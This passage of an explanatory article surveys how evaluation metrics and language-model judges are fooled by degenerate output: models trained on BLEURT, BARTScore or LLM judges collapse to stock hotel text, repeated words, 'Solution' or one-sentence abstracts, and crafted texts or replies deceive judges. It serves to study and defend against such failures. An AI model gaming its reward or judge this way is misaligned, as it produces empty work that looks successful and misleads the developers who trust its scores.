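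| Symbols and fragments of two or more words | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

The last version ranked first on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and second on METEOR. Mu and Lim averaged each system's rank on the three metrics, and this version came second overall, behind SimCLS. Reporting several metrics gave no more protection here than reporting both FKGL and BLEU did against a copied sentence with a stray full stop.

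A program could easily reject output that contains long runs of symbols, but the fragments would remain. Mu and Lim tried two grammar checks on 100 summaries. One, which compares the grammatical relations in the output with those in the reference, placed the attack above two of the six real systems. The other, which uses a grammar-correction program, correctly gave the attack the worst result.

### Fixed sentences that suit any reference

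Some newer metrics, such as BLEURT and COMET, are language models trained to predict human ratings of translations. On ordinary translations, their scores match those ratings more closely than BLEU scores do. But their training examples are mostly real attempts at translation, so training does little to determine how they score text that no translator would write.

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation programs to raise their scores on each of six metrics. When they trained an English-to-German program to raise its BLEURT score, that score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the program wrote one of two nearly identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff. The hotel text scored 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a", on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to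 1.

BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed differently. A German-to-English translation program trained to maximize this score often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the translation data, which contains many similar hotel reviews, so the program could easily produce such a text. BLEURT may also have learned to favour it from related data. The repetition probably scored well on BARTScore because repeated words are easy to predict. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not retrain BLEURT without the reviews to test the first.

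The other four metrics, including COMET and BERTScore, did not cause a collapse, and BLEURT caused one only for translation out of English. BERTScore did not cause a collapse even though a degenerate output, the single full stop, would have scored better. A program that starts with decent translations will hardly ever try a lone full stop, so training had little chance to reward it.

Combining metrics worked well as a defence in this case. When Yan and colleagues trained the English-to-German program on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, nearly all of its 3,003 outputs differed from one another, as they should. Scores on COMET and a similar metric also rose. However, no people rated the translations, and the researchers acknowledge that combining metrics cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

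COMET also gives low scores to most simple kinds of bad output. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used COMET to score German-to-English translations from 0 to 1. A real system's translations averaged 0.855, empty lines 0.353, fluent but unrelated sentences 0.334, and the same unrelated sentences with their words shuffled 0.264. The order is roughly right, although an empty translation arguably deserves 0. A version of COMET that uses no reference scored the empty line above the real translation for 8 of 550 sentences.

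Output in the wrong language was a more serious problem. When the references were in Russian, Ukrainian translations of the same English sentences scored 0.797, compared with 0.853 for Russian translations. A reader who knew only Russian would find a much bigger difference. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving empty and wrong-language outputs a score of 0 before averaging, and running a word-matching metric such as BLEU alongside COMET.

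A deliberate search can find much worse failures. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) looked for one text that COMET would rate highly as a translation of any source sentence. In the version published in 2026, *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text*, their text scored 79.1 out of 100 for English to Japanese and 67.8 for English to German. It outscored M2M100, a translation model that translated each sentence separately, in both language pairs. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi (2026) similarly reports a fixed text that matched or beat the human captions of many images on a similarity score.

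In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin altered words and letters in translations and found that the learned metrics BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tended to penalise the changes more than people did. So the same metric can score a slightly damaged translation too low and a meaningless one far too high.

### Blank answers and language-model judges

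Language-model judges are the usual proposed replacement for these metrics, and they agree with people better than FKGL does on ordinary text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on answers with no content. The judge received a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response was correct. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. The ten responses included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:", and a reliable judge would have rejected all of them.

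Where Zhao and colleagues reported it, the table also gives a judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one collection | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
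| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5 7B trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM (the same, with extra bad examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Claude 4 Sonnet was fooled most often by a blank space, which it accepted as the answer to more than half of the questions in a collection of school mathematics problems. A model's agreement with people barely predicted this weakness. The larger Qwen model, for example, agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o but accepted over four times as many empty responses.

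Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident while training a model with the larger Qwen model as the judge. The trained model's answers shrank to phrases such as "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

Their main defence was to train a judge on 20,000 additional bad examples, each consisting of only the first sentence of an answer. This almost eliminated the errors without much reducing the judge's agreement with people. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge, which alone lowered the smaller Qwen model's error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples lowered it further, to 0.1%.

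Two simpler defences had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five attempts lowered the larger Qwen model's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, helped much more, reducing the larger model's error rate on one set of arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been working out the answer itself and approving the correct answer instead of the response. This defence would not work for a rewriting task, because the judge needs the input text to check whether the rewrite preserves its meaning.

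These judges checked answers to questions and date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to current models that rate rewrites. But judges that score quality have had similar problems. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes an attack on Alibaba Cloud's commercial judging service, which scores answers out of 10. The attack added irrelevant text to the end of a flawed answer and left its errors unchanged. The overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 as the length of the added text varied.

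Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, gave the same reply to all 805 instructions in a benchmark where GPT-4 chose the better of two answers. A reply designed to confuse the judge about which text it was comparing won 86.5% of the time. Replies that praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so simple self-praise does not seem to work.

Some developers now warn the judge about such tricks. The judging prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes an instruction to check whether an output is "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and, if so, to treat it as very poor. A warning is easy to add, but it is more likely to help against obvious manipulation than against an answer that is merely too short.

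*ACTG-ARL*, by Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), studies programs that write artificial biology abstracts. Each abstract had to match eight requirements, such as the research area and the organism studied, and a language model checked how many it met. Training on this score taught the program to write single-sentence "abstracts", while real abstracts in the collection average around 300 tokens. One of these sentences, about memory in fruit flies, met all eight requirements.

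Hu and colleagues solved this by continuing to train the program on full-length examples while rewarding it for meeting the requirements. The examples were the best of several abstracts the program had written before the reward training began. The new version met about as many requirements as the one that wrote single sentences, and its text stayed close in style to real abstracts. This defence can work without a better judge if good examples are available.

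### Judges that favour harder text

A judge's preferences can also run counter to FKGL. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared the FKGL of 99,277 research abstracts with quality scores from three ChatGPT models. The models saw only each article's title and abstract. The articles came from a 2021 assessment of research at UK universities.

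ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to articles with harder-to-read abstracts. In clinical medicine, the rank correlation between FKGL and ChatGPT's scores was 0.329, compared with 0.124 for human scores. In public health, the correlations were 0.218 and 0.037. (Two of the paper's tables appear to have each other's captions, so these figures come from its text.) ChatGPT's scores rose significantly with FKGL in 23 of the 34 subject areas, and human scores did in nine. In six areas, including education, human scores fell as FKGL rose.

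The human scores are a weak standard. For the medical figures above, they were Thelwall's own estimates. For the 34 subject areas, each article received the average score of its university department, which tends to weaken any correlation. This averaging could explain why the correlations with human scores were smaller, but not why some were negative.

Kousha and Thelwall also stress that they did not test cause and effect. Articles with complex statistics may both have harder abstracts and be better research. Rewriting the same abstracts in plainer language and scoring them again would be a simple test. Until someone does this, a developer who asks a judge to rate the overall quality of a plain-language summary should check that the judge does not give lower scores for plain language.

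### Which failures matter most to a developer

Some of these attacks required detailed knowledge of the metric, while others happened without anyone looking for them.

| Degenerate text | Knowledge needed | Obvious to a person? | Would ordinary training find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray full stops (FKGL) | The formula | Yes | Yes, it has |
| Fragments (ROUGE, METEOR) | The formula and example summaries | Yes | Probably, in a milder form |
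| Single full stop (BERTScore) | None | Yes | It did not when Yan and colleagues tried |
| Hotel text (BLEURT) | None | Yes, beside the source | Yes, it has |
| Fixed text (COMET) | The ability to run the metric many times | Yes, beside the source | Unlikely |
| "Solution" (judge) | None | Yes | Yes, it has |
| Reply that confuses the judge | The judge's prompt | Yes | Unlikely |
| One-sentence abstract (judge) | None | Yes, from its length | Yes, it has |

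Attacks that require a long search or a copy of the judge's prompt matter mainly when someone has a reason to cheat, as in a public competition. For an honest developer, the bigger risk is failures that emerge in training without anyone looking for them. Training has exposed such failures in BLEURT, BARTScore and two kinds of judge as well as in FKGL. But FKGL is easier to game than most, since a stray full stop is enough.

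A developer can catch many of these failures by reading some of the output. The two hotel texts made up 36% of the German translations, so a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. But if only one output in a hundred were degenerate, a developer would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.
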